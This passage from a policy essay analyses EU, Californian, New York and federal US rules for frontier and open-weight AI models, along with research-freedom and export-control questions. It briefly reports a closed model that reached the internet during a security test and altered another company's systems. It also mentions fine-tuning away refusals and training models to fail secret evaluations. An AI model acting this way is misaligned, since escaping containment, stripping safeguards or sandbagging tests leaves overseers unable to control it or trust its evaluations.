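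A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, rented at $2 an hour, would perform 10²⁵ operations for about $14 million and 10²⁶ for about $139 million. Ai2 might have about $27 million of its award left for final runs, which would buy about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to cross the European threshold but not the American one. South Korea's planned frontier project could cross both. At that speed, 10,000 processors would pass 10²⁵ operations in a month and 10²⁶ in about ten months, and the new Nvidia processors planned for the project are much faster.

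The Commission's counting rules favour open research in two small ways. Developers don't have to count experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something, so most of Ai2's exploratory work wouldn't count. They must count the computing used to generate synthetic training data unless the data is publicly accessible. A fully open project can therefore have a lower official total than a closed one that did the same work.

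A public project could also exceed the threshold unexpectedly by continuing to train its own model, because the Commission treats the result as the same model and counts all the computing together. The team with the 70-billion-weight model could add 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or about nine trillion word-pieces, before it reached 10²⁵. Two or three rounds of further training might be enough. The Commission also allows estimates to be off by 30%, so a team that calculates 8 × 10²⁴ may already have exceeded the threshold.

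### Europe's exemption for open models

The AI Act gives developers that put a general-purpose model on the European market four main duties: to keep technical documentation for regulators, give other companies the information they need to build on the model, follow a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the systemic-risk threshold, so the notification can be due before training has finished.

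A developer can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This should become easier as the best models improve, and a public team with a mediocre model just over 10²⁵ FLOP would have a good case. Citing its safeguards would not help, because the Commission doesn't accept them as grounds for removing a model from the category.

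Open-source developers are exempt from the two documentation duties, and those outside the EU also don't need a representative there. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to delay its rules on high-risk systems and add prohibitions, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which shows the consolidated text as of 27 July, still contains the exemption and its limit.

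"Open source" has a looser meaning here than in the Open Source Initiative's definition. The developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, but not the training data or code, so an open-weight model can qualify. The licence may also contain proportionate safety restrictions, whereas the Open Source Initiative requires freedom to use a system for any purpose. The Commission is stricter about business terms. A developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, requires an extra licence above a certain number of users, or limits the model to research.

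Under that last rule, a university laboratory that publishes weights for scientists only, perhaps because it worries about misuse, has to produce documentation that it could avoid by letting everyone use them. The laboratory does not have to produce it if its work falls under the separate exclusion for scientific research, but that exclusion is also limited.

People who modify someone else's model usually take on no duties. As a rough test, the Commission treats them as providers of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, their ordinary duties cover only the modification. A chemist whose fine-tuning uses 1/200,000 of the original compute is below that threshold by a factor of nearly 70,000.

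This is generous to researchers, but it also misses a dangerous change. Someone can train away a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original compute, repost the weights and remain far below the threshold. The Commission could still treat the compute figure as only indicative and argue that the change met the underlying criterion, a significant increase in systemic risk, but it would then have to find the person responsible.

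Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Apertus came out a month too late to qualify. When a consortium releases a model, the coordinator is usually the responsible party, so one university can bear the legal duties for work shared by a dozen institutions.

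### California before and after the veto

California's first attempt, SB 1047, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic misuse. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected in *Fortune* in August 2024 that the bill would hold developers responsible for what others did with their models. She expected companies to stop publishing weights, which would leave academics and students without models to study. Other academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, supported the bill.

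No university was likely to spend $100 million on one model, so the threat to academic research was indirect: liability could lead companies to keep their weights private. Nobody could measure in advance how many would do so. The final text limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, which met one of the objections. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law based on model size would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

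Newsom then convened a group of experts, and a California Legislature analysis describes the next bill, SB 53, as a much narrower attempt to carry out their recommendations. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 does not make developers liable for downstream misuse, which removed the main reason to fear that companies would stop publishing weights. But Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, because the bill's drafters removed models below the compute threshold, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

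The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed that September, has no exemption for open models or universities. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report when deploying it, with basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. These developers must also report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protect employees who raise concerns.

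Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. The statute sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for these developers, but no such fines for smaller ones. A non-profit such as Ai2 would therefore face fairly light duties even if it developed a frontier model.

The Legislature acknowledged in the bill that models behind the frontier may become dangerous and need further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, considering the views of academics and the open-source community. It can only recommend changes, because the drafters dropped a provision letting the attorney general adjust the definition.

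The same statute contains the plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. A consortium of 14 members, four of them from universities, research institutions and national laboratories, must design a state-owned cloud platform and make reasonable efforts to place it within the University of California. It must report by 1 January 2027 on costs, possible funding and the choice of users. But the CalCompute provisions take effect only if the state appropriates money for them, and the statute provides none.

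SB 53 doesn't exempt models trained on CalCompute either. If the cluster grew large enough for a training run above 10²⁶ operations, California might both fund a frontier model and regulate its developer under the same act. The duties would probably not discourage a university much, but it would have to work out whether its hospital income made it a "large" developer.

### New York's exemption for universities

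New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and approved amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. An earlier version defined large developers as those that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million on frontier models in total.

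The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers face fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. They must also file a disclosure statement and help pay for the office that oversees them.

New York's law is more favorable to universities. It does not apply to accredited colleges and universities "in New York state" to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to the state's research institutions. California did not exempt its own public cluster, CalCompute.

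The exemption depends on an institution's location and type, neither of which has an obvious connection to safety. A private university in Massachusetts that trained a frontier model and offered it in New York would not be exempt under the law's wording. Nor would a non-profit research institute, even if it did the same work as an exempt university. Public universities may fall outside the law for a different reason, since it applies to "persons", defined as individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations.

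These differences matter little for now, because no academic project comes near 10²⁶ operations, but they would matter a great deal to a national or multi-state project on the scale South Korea is planning.

### The American review and its missing text

The federal government uses a voluntary test based on capability. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

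A draft in May had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Both versions ruled out using the review to require licences or prior approval. The order does not exclude open-weight models and has no provisions specific to universities. Officials excluded open models in August, in the framework that implements the order.

The government had still not published that framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios reports that the framework explicitly states that it does not restrict open models after release. Administration officials previewed it to companies, but Stan writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that open-source developers were largely left out. Mitchell reports that one researcher has requested a copy under freedom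 of information law.

Officials have good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them, but those reasons don't apply to the rules. A university planning a large open model can't tell what "open" means in the framework. It might or might not cover a model that starts as a hosted service and becomes open-weight three months later, as GLM-5.3 did in less time. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained in TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) that the United States still has no predictable, statutory review process.

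The exemption may also be temporary. In July, before the August meeting, Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported that further executive action was possible because of concerns about China. Lobbying has continued, and on 2 December the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

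The state laws may not last in their present form either. Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### A research project from training to commercial use

Suppose a private university in New York works with partner laboratories in California and Germany to train the 400-billion-weight model from the table. The university shares the model with them and publishes the weights, and a company later builds a product on it. The statutes would probably treat the project as follows.

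| Stage | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Outside, if the purpose is solely research | Covered from the start if the university is within the law's reach | Exempt as academic research |
| Sharing the model so that others can test it | Outside, if it remains scientific work | Not a deployment, so no public report | Exempt |
| Sharing it so that chemists can use it | Outside, if solely for research | A deployment, so the university must publish a report | Probably exempt |
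| Publishing the weights | Covered if part of a commercial activity, even when free | A deployment | Unclear |
| A company builds a product on the weights | Covered, usually with the university as the model's provider | The company has no duties as a frontier developer | Apparently nobody has those duties |

The EU AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) also states that research models can be fully exempt. But if a university intends from the start to release its model commercially, and knows that training will take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, it may have to notify the Commission during training.

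Under California law, whether sharing a model counts as "deployment" depends more on the purpose than on how many people receive it. Giving the weights to another laboratory mainly to evaluate or improve the model doesn't count, but giving them to chemists who want to study molecules probably does. Many collaborations have both purposes, so the university would be wise to write the report anyway, which would take a member of staff perhaps an afternoon.

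The European exemption becomes uncertain when a model is published. The Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market, and a free download can still be part of a commercial activity. A university that publishes weights purely to let others check its results has a reasonable argument that it isn't engaged in commercial activity. The argument weakens if a company helped pay for the model, if the university sells support for it, or if the licence invites businesses to build on it. Public funders often want licences that do this, as Apertus shows, so a project that succeeds in spreading its model can lose its research status.

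New York's law exempts a university "to the extent" that it is doing academic research, but doesn't settle whether posting a model's weights publicly is part of that research. Scientists would say that publication is part of research, while a regulator could reply that giving a company a working product is not.

Both states define a frontier developer as someone who trained a frontier model with enough computing power. This leaves a larger gap, because the definition doesn't cover a company that downloads the university's weights and runs them for millions of customers with little or no fine-tuning. In California, the university would at least have published its report. In New York, if the exemption covers publication, the model could reach the same customers without anyone having to report an incident.

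The EU avoids this by keeping someone responsible. The university normally remains the provider when the company builds on its model. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the European market, a company that brings the model there in its own product becomes the provider. A university could avoid European duties this way, but the restriction would mean its licence was no longer open source.

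### Whether open models deserve lighter duties

The AI Act's stated reasons for treating open models leniently are that they are more transparent and that they help research and the economy. The transparency argument is convincing but limited. A company with the weights and good instructions has less need for a confidential file from the developer. The EU keeps the duties on copyright and training content because the weights provide little information about either, so its exemption roughly matches what openness provides.

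The economic and scientific benefits of open models are a reason to subsidise them, or to spare small developers some expense, but those benefits don't make a model less capable of helping an attacker. Some open developers, such as Meta and Alibaba, are also large enough to afford compliance staff. Where cost is the concern, a revenue test identifies the developers who need relief more accurately than an exemption for openness.

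Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that open-weight and closed models should be treated equally. He cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. In August Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the federal framework, publishing the weights would exempt version 1.2 from the review without making it safer.

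Critics reply that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also get around closed models' safeguards, through distillation or fine-tuning. The comparison is weak, since a company that hosts a model can still block an account or change a filter. A better answer is that testing the model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, shows officials what an attacker could get.

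MacCarthy would ban open models that fail the test, and expects enforcement against repositories and cloud companies to keep them away from most users. This might prevent casual misuse, but testing is far more useful before publication, while the developer can still withhold the weights. MacCarthy accepts that international agreements are necessary for models from countries that refuse to take part.

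Some duties make less sense for open models. Protecting weights against theft is pointless once anyone can download them, and the Commission's power to have a model recalled from the market achieves little by then. It is fair to drop such duties after release, but the decision to release matters more without those later controls.

The American framework therefore exempts open models from the duty they have the weakest case for avoiding. One explanation is political. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seems to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than competition from Chinese models. Another is practical, since most open models are behind the frontier and a month's delay would be a nuisance. But a capability test already solves the practical problem. If Olmo or Apertus scored far below the benchmark, its developers would have nothing to submit. If a publicly funded model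 ever scored above it, officials would have the same reason to examine it as they have for a closed model.

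## What research freedom protects, and whether it covers releasing a model

Scholars who consider posting a model's weights part of their research can appeal to a long-standing freedom to publish their findings. That freedom has several sources, which protect different people from different kinds of interference.

### Where the freedom comes from

American professors most often cite the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) agreed with an association of colleges. It entitles teachers, including researchers who do not teach, to "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results", as long as they also do their other academic work. Professors who do research for money need an understanding with their university. The statement justifies the freedom by the common good, which it says depends on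 the free search for truth, and adds that the freedom carries duties. It is not a law, and it binds a university mainly through the contracts and handbooks that adopt it.

American law protects research through the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. In *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967) the Supreme Court called academic freedom "a special concern of the First Amendment". The amendment restricts government bodies, including public universities, but not private universities or companies.

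Under Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and academic freedom shall be respected. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law such as the AI Act. It allows limits on these rights if the limits have a basis in law, leave the core of the right intact and are proportionate to their purpose. A European court could therefore ask directly whether a ban on releasing a model was proportionate, while an American court would probably first ask whether model weights are speech.

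UNESCO's 2017 Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers has the broadest scope but the least legal force, because it does not bind governments. It recommends that they let researchers pursue and defend the truth as they see it. It also recognises researchers' right to withdraw from a project on grounds of conscience, and mentions research with both peaceful and harmful uses as a case where they might do so.

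A scholar's freedom and a university's freedom are usually compatible, but they conflict when a university stops its own professor from releasing something. The 1940 statement favours the professor, but American courts have been less sure. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Urofsky v. Gilmore* that any special constitutional right of academic freedom belongs to the university. A professor whose university refuses to host a risky model would therefore probably have a better case under the faculty handbook than under the Constitution.

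Freedom from interference also differs from a claim to resources. The 1940 statement calls for tenure and enough economic security to attract able people, but it doesn't guarantee research facilities. UNESCO asks governments to fund science, and Germany's Constitutional Court held in 1973 that the state must support free scholarship with staff, money and organisation. None of this gives an individual scholar a right to specific equipment, so a claim to computing power or to companies' closed models needs a separate argument. A researcher who already has a model's weights and wants to post them is claiming only freedom from interference.

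### From publishing results to publishing weights

The argument that restricting release violates research freedom is short:

1. Scholars may publish the results of their research.
2. The weights of a model that scholars have trained are a result of their research.
3. Scholars may therefore publish the weights.

Hardly anyone rejects the first premise, but people who accept it are thinking of research findings. A doctor may publish the outcome of a clinical trial but not the patients' names. A chemist who makes a new poison may describe it in a journal but not mail samples to readers. Few scientists regard these rules as attacks on their freedom, so the premise does not cover everything a laboratory produces.

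The second premise is true, but weights are also a tool that people can use directly. Someone can download Kimi K3 and use it to attack a company's network without learning anything about how Moonshot trained it. Someone who reads a paper has to understand it and then do the work it describes. A complete training recipe narrows the difference, since anyone with enough processors could follow it, but most attackers couldn't afford the processors.

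Scholars can often publish their findings without releasing a model's weights. When OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, they described their methods and reported the test scores but didn't release the altered model. Other claims are harder to check from a paper alone. A sceptic who doubts that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resist retraining can test this properly only by attacking those same models or paying to train new ones. Attacking the existing models requires giving the sceptic a copy of the weights, but it doesn't require letting everyone download them.

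So the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that if other scientists need a model's weights to check a claim, a rule against sharing them burdens research, and the state owes those scientists a good reason for it. Sharing the weights with a few approved laboratories would reduce the burden but not remove it. Approved laboratories tend to be well known, and openness is valuable partly because an unknown student may notice something they all missed.

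### Bernstein, Junger and the export of encryption

American courts faced a similar problem in the 1990s over encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them. The government treated encryption software as a munition because it feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their communications.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), he described it in a paper and in two programs in C, and later wrote English instructions for programming it. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish any of these, and it said he needed one for all of them. After he sued in 1995, the department said that its rules had not restricted the paper.

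District Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech. In December she held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. By then the government was moving regulation of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. In August 1997 Patel struck down that department's rules too, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

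Under the Commerce Department's rules, posting an encryption program where foreigners could download it counted as exporting it. A scientist could send the same code abroad in a printed book but needed a licence to send it on a floppy disk. Other software was exempt if it was already public or came from fundamental research, but encryption software was not. Officials judged each application by whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, who had no deadline. No court could review the final decision.

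In May 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Patel's judgment 2–1 on narrower grounds. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to convey ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the rules gave officials "boundless discretion" without adequate safeguards. The court did not rule out all licensing of such software. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, the opinion lets a licensing system hold up speech only for a brief, specified period and requires a quick appeal in which the censor must prove the need for suppression.

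The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then loosened its rules, and the appeals court sent the case back. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but Patel ruled against him in 2003 because he lacked standing, the personal stake that a plaintiff needs to sue.

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried about whether he could admit foreign students to the class. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code but needed a licence for the electronic version. The district court ruled against Junger because it considered the code "inherently functional". The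 AAUP supported his appeal, arguing that the First Amendment protects such code most clearly in an academic setting.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court also said judges should consider what a program does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

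The encryption cases established that writing something in code doesn't remove its First Amendment protection, but they left the government considerable room to regulate what code does. The common summary, "code is speech", therefore claims too much. In 2001 the Second Circuit applied the First Amendment to a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs and still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did and only incidentally affected what it expressed.

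### Whether weights are like source code

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the comparison between weights and source code fails because people write source code partly for other people to read. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code for a small model, but even an expert sees only a long list of numbers in the model's weights. People use the weights to make a computer do something. Rozenshtein doesn't deny that someone can learn from them, but borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's reply that padlocks aren't speech, even though the best way to learn how one works is to take it apart.

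Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree, and compare weights to object code, the machine-readable version of source code. They say the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code, but Rozenshtein says the court explicitly left that question open. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also regard weights as functional and their release as conduct.

One objection is that seismograph readings and DNA sequences are unreadable too, yet scientists routinely publish them. Rozenshtein replies that people mainly use weights to run models, whereas scientific data describes the world. That reply is convincing for Kimi K3, which most people download to use, but less so for Pythia or Olmo's intermediate checkpoints, which are valuable mainly for study. If primary use determines whether a model is protected, the models most important to science have the strongest claim,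 and they are also among the least dangerous.

The fullest opposing argument is in Paradis (2024), *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Paradis separates the algorithms that run a model from its weights. Algorithms are instructions, which governments have more freedom to regulate. A language model's weights are data distilled from an enormous body of human speech, and people chose which speech to include and how much influence to give it. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that compiling other people's speech is itself expression. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would describe the world differently from one trained on MSNBC's, so the selection expresses a point of view.

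Paradis also argues that speech doesn't have to be readable in its raw form. Nobody can read the pits on a CD or the bytes of a photograph, yet both carry protected expression once a machine decodes them. On this view, a law aimed at the size or distribution of language models must survive strict scrutiny, which means the government must have a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than that interest requires.

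The analogy between a music file and a language model is weakest where it depends on decoding. A music file plays back the song the artist recorded, while a language model will write an essay on either side of almost any question, depending on the request. Paradis accepts the difference but finds no rule in existing law that speech must convey one definite idea. The argument also gives scientists less protection than it seems to, because Paradis assumes that protein-folding models get only the protection that scientific data gets. A biologist's specialised model could therefore have a weaker claim to protection than a company's chatbot.

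Another argument relies on the rights of people who use models. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs, partly because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. Rozenshtein accepts that cutting people off from models might violate users' rights, but points out that most users rely on hosted services and never need the weights. That reply doesn't work for researchers who want to see what happens inside the model.

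Weights probably have less protection than source code, and papers about them have much more than either. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but concludes that any system for licensing them should still include First Amendment safeguards. This is sensible because the safeguards are useful even if no court would require them.

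### A licence with a deadline and a judge

Mark and Scher, who work at organisations concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, want the government to be able to stop dangerous releases. They used earlier cases about film censorship, parades and permits to work out what a licensing law would need. Officials must follow clear standards and decide promptly, applicants must be able to go to court, and the government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal. How much more the government must show depends on what it restricts and why.

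| What the government restricts | How a court might treat it, on Mark and Scher's analysis | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| A research paper, by classifying it | A classic prior restraint on speech | That publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
| Release of a model, because of what it can say | A restriction based on content | A compelling interest, and a rule no broader than necessary |
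| Release of a model, because of what it can do | A restriction neutral as to content | An important interest that the rule substantially serves |
| Release of weights, if weights are not speech | Ordinary regulation | Authority from Congress and fair procedure |

The two middle cases can be hard to tell apart. A test for help with biological weapons examines the text that a model writes, so a court might treat it as a test of content. Mark and Scher think the government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban even training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

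Stopping a paper is much harder. In 1979 a district judge ordered the magazine *The Progressive* not to print an article that supposedly explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the order. Even though the weapon's power was well known, the restraint lasted only until someone else published. American regulators would face the same problem if they tried to block the release of a model when a Chinese company already offers an equal one.

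The government may lack the authority to set up a licensing system on its own. Mark and Scher expect courts to require new legislation. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights.

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows what the safeguards are meant to prevent, although it did not stop anyone from publishing weights. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a secret letter without warning. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, applied it to foreign nationals in general, and did not explain which military uses the models served. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that licensing may be necessary but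 calls the decision arbitrary because it was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold. A lawsuit filed on 23 June argued, among other things, that the models count as informational materials, which Congress has exempted from some sanctions.

An invented case shows how a better system might work. A university trains a model that scores above a published danger threshold, then applies to release it openly. The agency has 30 days to decide. If it refuses, it must go to a judge within two weeks and prove that this release would add serious risk, showing any classified evidence to the judge in private. Meanwhile, the university can publish its paper and let outside laboratories test the model under supervision.

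The hardest detail is what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Under free-speech law, a speaker can normally go ahead if the government is late, so the university could release the model. A late decision on a parade permit or a film does limited damage, but nobody can recall published weights, so a clerk's mistake could put a dangerous model into circulation permanently. A safer rule would be that a missed deadline triggers an immediate court hearing, and the university can release the model by default only if the agency fails to appear. That would protect the university from endless delay, but judges would have to settle difficult technical questions within days.

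### Altered flu and the review of experiments

Scientists have argued about dangerous results before. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal stand-in for people. H5N1 seldom infects humans but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. Both groups had American government funding and wanted to find out whether the virus could start a pandemic and which mutations health officials should watch for.

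An American advisory board on biosecurity reviewed the papers after the work was finished and they had been submitted to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 it recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work. The board had no power to censor the journals, but they held the papers back while the argument continued. Officials hoped to give the missing details to scientists who needed them, but could not set up a workable system in time. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, and the pause lasted a year.

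Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full, after a delay. In March the American board reviewed revised versions and approved Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. The journals published both papers by the end of June. The Dutch government had meanwhile told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript abroad. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court later upheld the requirement, but an appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015, ruling that Fouchier had no case to bring because he had already received his licence. Like Bernstein's, his lawsuit ended without settling whether the state may require a licence for a scientific publication.

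Much of the resentment came from the timing. The experiments had passed safety review and a public agency had paid for them, but officials asked whether the results should be published only after they existed. The American government responded in March 2012 with a policy requiring its agencies to look for such risks in work they funded. The policy covered seven kinds of experiment on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. Researchers can plan around a rule like that. The equivalent for AI would be to agree on the conditions for releasing weights before the training run, when the team can still change the data or the size of the model.

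Biologists have worked under limits on experiments for decades. After scientists raised concerns about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, they met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss precautions. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the following year. University committees check proposed experiments against these guidelines, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous work and little or no approval for routine work. The committees can restrict how researchers handle an organism, but researchers remain free to draw their own conclusions about it.

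Ethics boards, which review experiments on people, have a more mixed reputation. Few scientists would defend a return to experiments on people without their consent. But historians complained for years that boards designed for medicine were reviewing their interviews as if they were drug trials, and a 2018 revision of the federal rules excluded oral history. The historians accepted that research can harm people, but objected to a procedure that ignored how little danger their own research posed. A release rule that made a student file a risk assessment for a model with 275 million weights would deserve the same complaint.

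These precedents don't decide how to treat weights, which resemble both the flu paper and the virus. Weights are information, like the paper, so anyone can copy them easily and a leak anywhere defeats the restriction. They also work, as the virus does, whether or not the recipient understands how. Biologists publish a great deal about pathogens while keeping the samples locked up. AI researchers can likewise publish a paper and withhold the weights when the scientific value is in the paper. This doesn't work when the dangerous detail is also the finding, as it was with Fouchier's mutations.

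### Frightened researchers and unexamined companies

Vague rules can stop research that no official would have forbidden. The Ninth Circuit, quoting an earlier Supreme Court opinion, said that an official's unlimited discretion "intimidates parties into censoring their own speech", even if the official never abuses it. Bernstein's evidence included sworn statements from Junger, who said he had withheld work for fear of breaking the rules, and from someone who had faced a criminal investigation for putting encryption software online.

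Legal risk easily deters universities because their lawyers are blamed for violations but get no credit for discoveries. A laboratory that is unsure whether a model needs approval may not train it, and nobody will record the lost research. American policy leaves much unclear to researchers. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, points out that outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished federal review framework lets developers share models with other governments. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, adds that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. An administration could use that power against a developer it disliked, and a professor who depends on federal grants has less protection than a large company.

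The other strong argument for openness is that independent outsiders must check what powerful companies say about their products. According to the July letter that Microsoft published, open weights let a broad community examine a model's behaviour and find its flaws. If a model is closed, the company chooses which outsiders may study it and can withdraw their access. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) agree that openness allows independent oversight, but they warn that large technology companies can also use it to entrench their power.

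A right to release weights does only a limited amount for scrutiny. It protects researchers and companies that want to publish their own models, but it can't make a company open a model it prefers to keep closed. A broad reading of the First Amendment could even make such companies harder to examine. Elon Musk's xAI has used the amendment to challenge AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, arguing that the law compels speech. A judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to Lawfare. If choosing training data is protected expression, as Barthold and Paradis argue, the principle that helps a university publish its weights may also help a company keep its training data secret.

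People who favour restriction can accept nearly all of this and still refuse to let a university post a sufficiently dangerous model, without objecting to anyone's ideas or wanting to stop a paper. They argue that if a model could help a novice cause an epidemic, the people at risk never agreed to take part, and research ethics has long held that a scientist's curiosity does not justify endangering people without their consent. Exempting academics would leave those people at risk, because an attacker can use a university's weights as easily as a company's. The objection applies to very few models, and to none that universities have released so far, which is a good reason to write the threshold down before a university model reaches it.

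## Export controls in a university laboratory

American researchers already work under rules about which foreign colleagues may handle their models, although officials wrote most of those rules with machine tools, chips and chemicals in mind. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods, software and know-how that also have military uses. A laboratory first has to work out whether it is exporting anything. It then looks for an exclusion that takes its research outside the regulations. If it finds none, it must determine whether the particular transfer requires a licence.

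### Exports that never leave the building

Emailing a file abroad is an export. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, so is releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a professor in Ohio explains a controlled chip design to a student who is a Chinese citizen, the law treats that as an export to China.

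"Technology" here means information necessary for developing, producing or using an item. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, people release it by letting a foreign person inspect something that reveals it, or by talking or writing about it. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the deemed-export rule exempts citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals" such as refugees, so it mainly concerns students and staff on temporary visas. BIS lists universities among the typical users of deemed-export licences.

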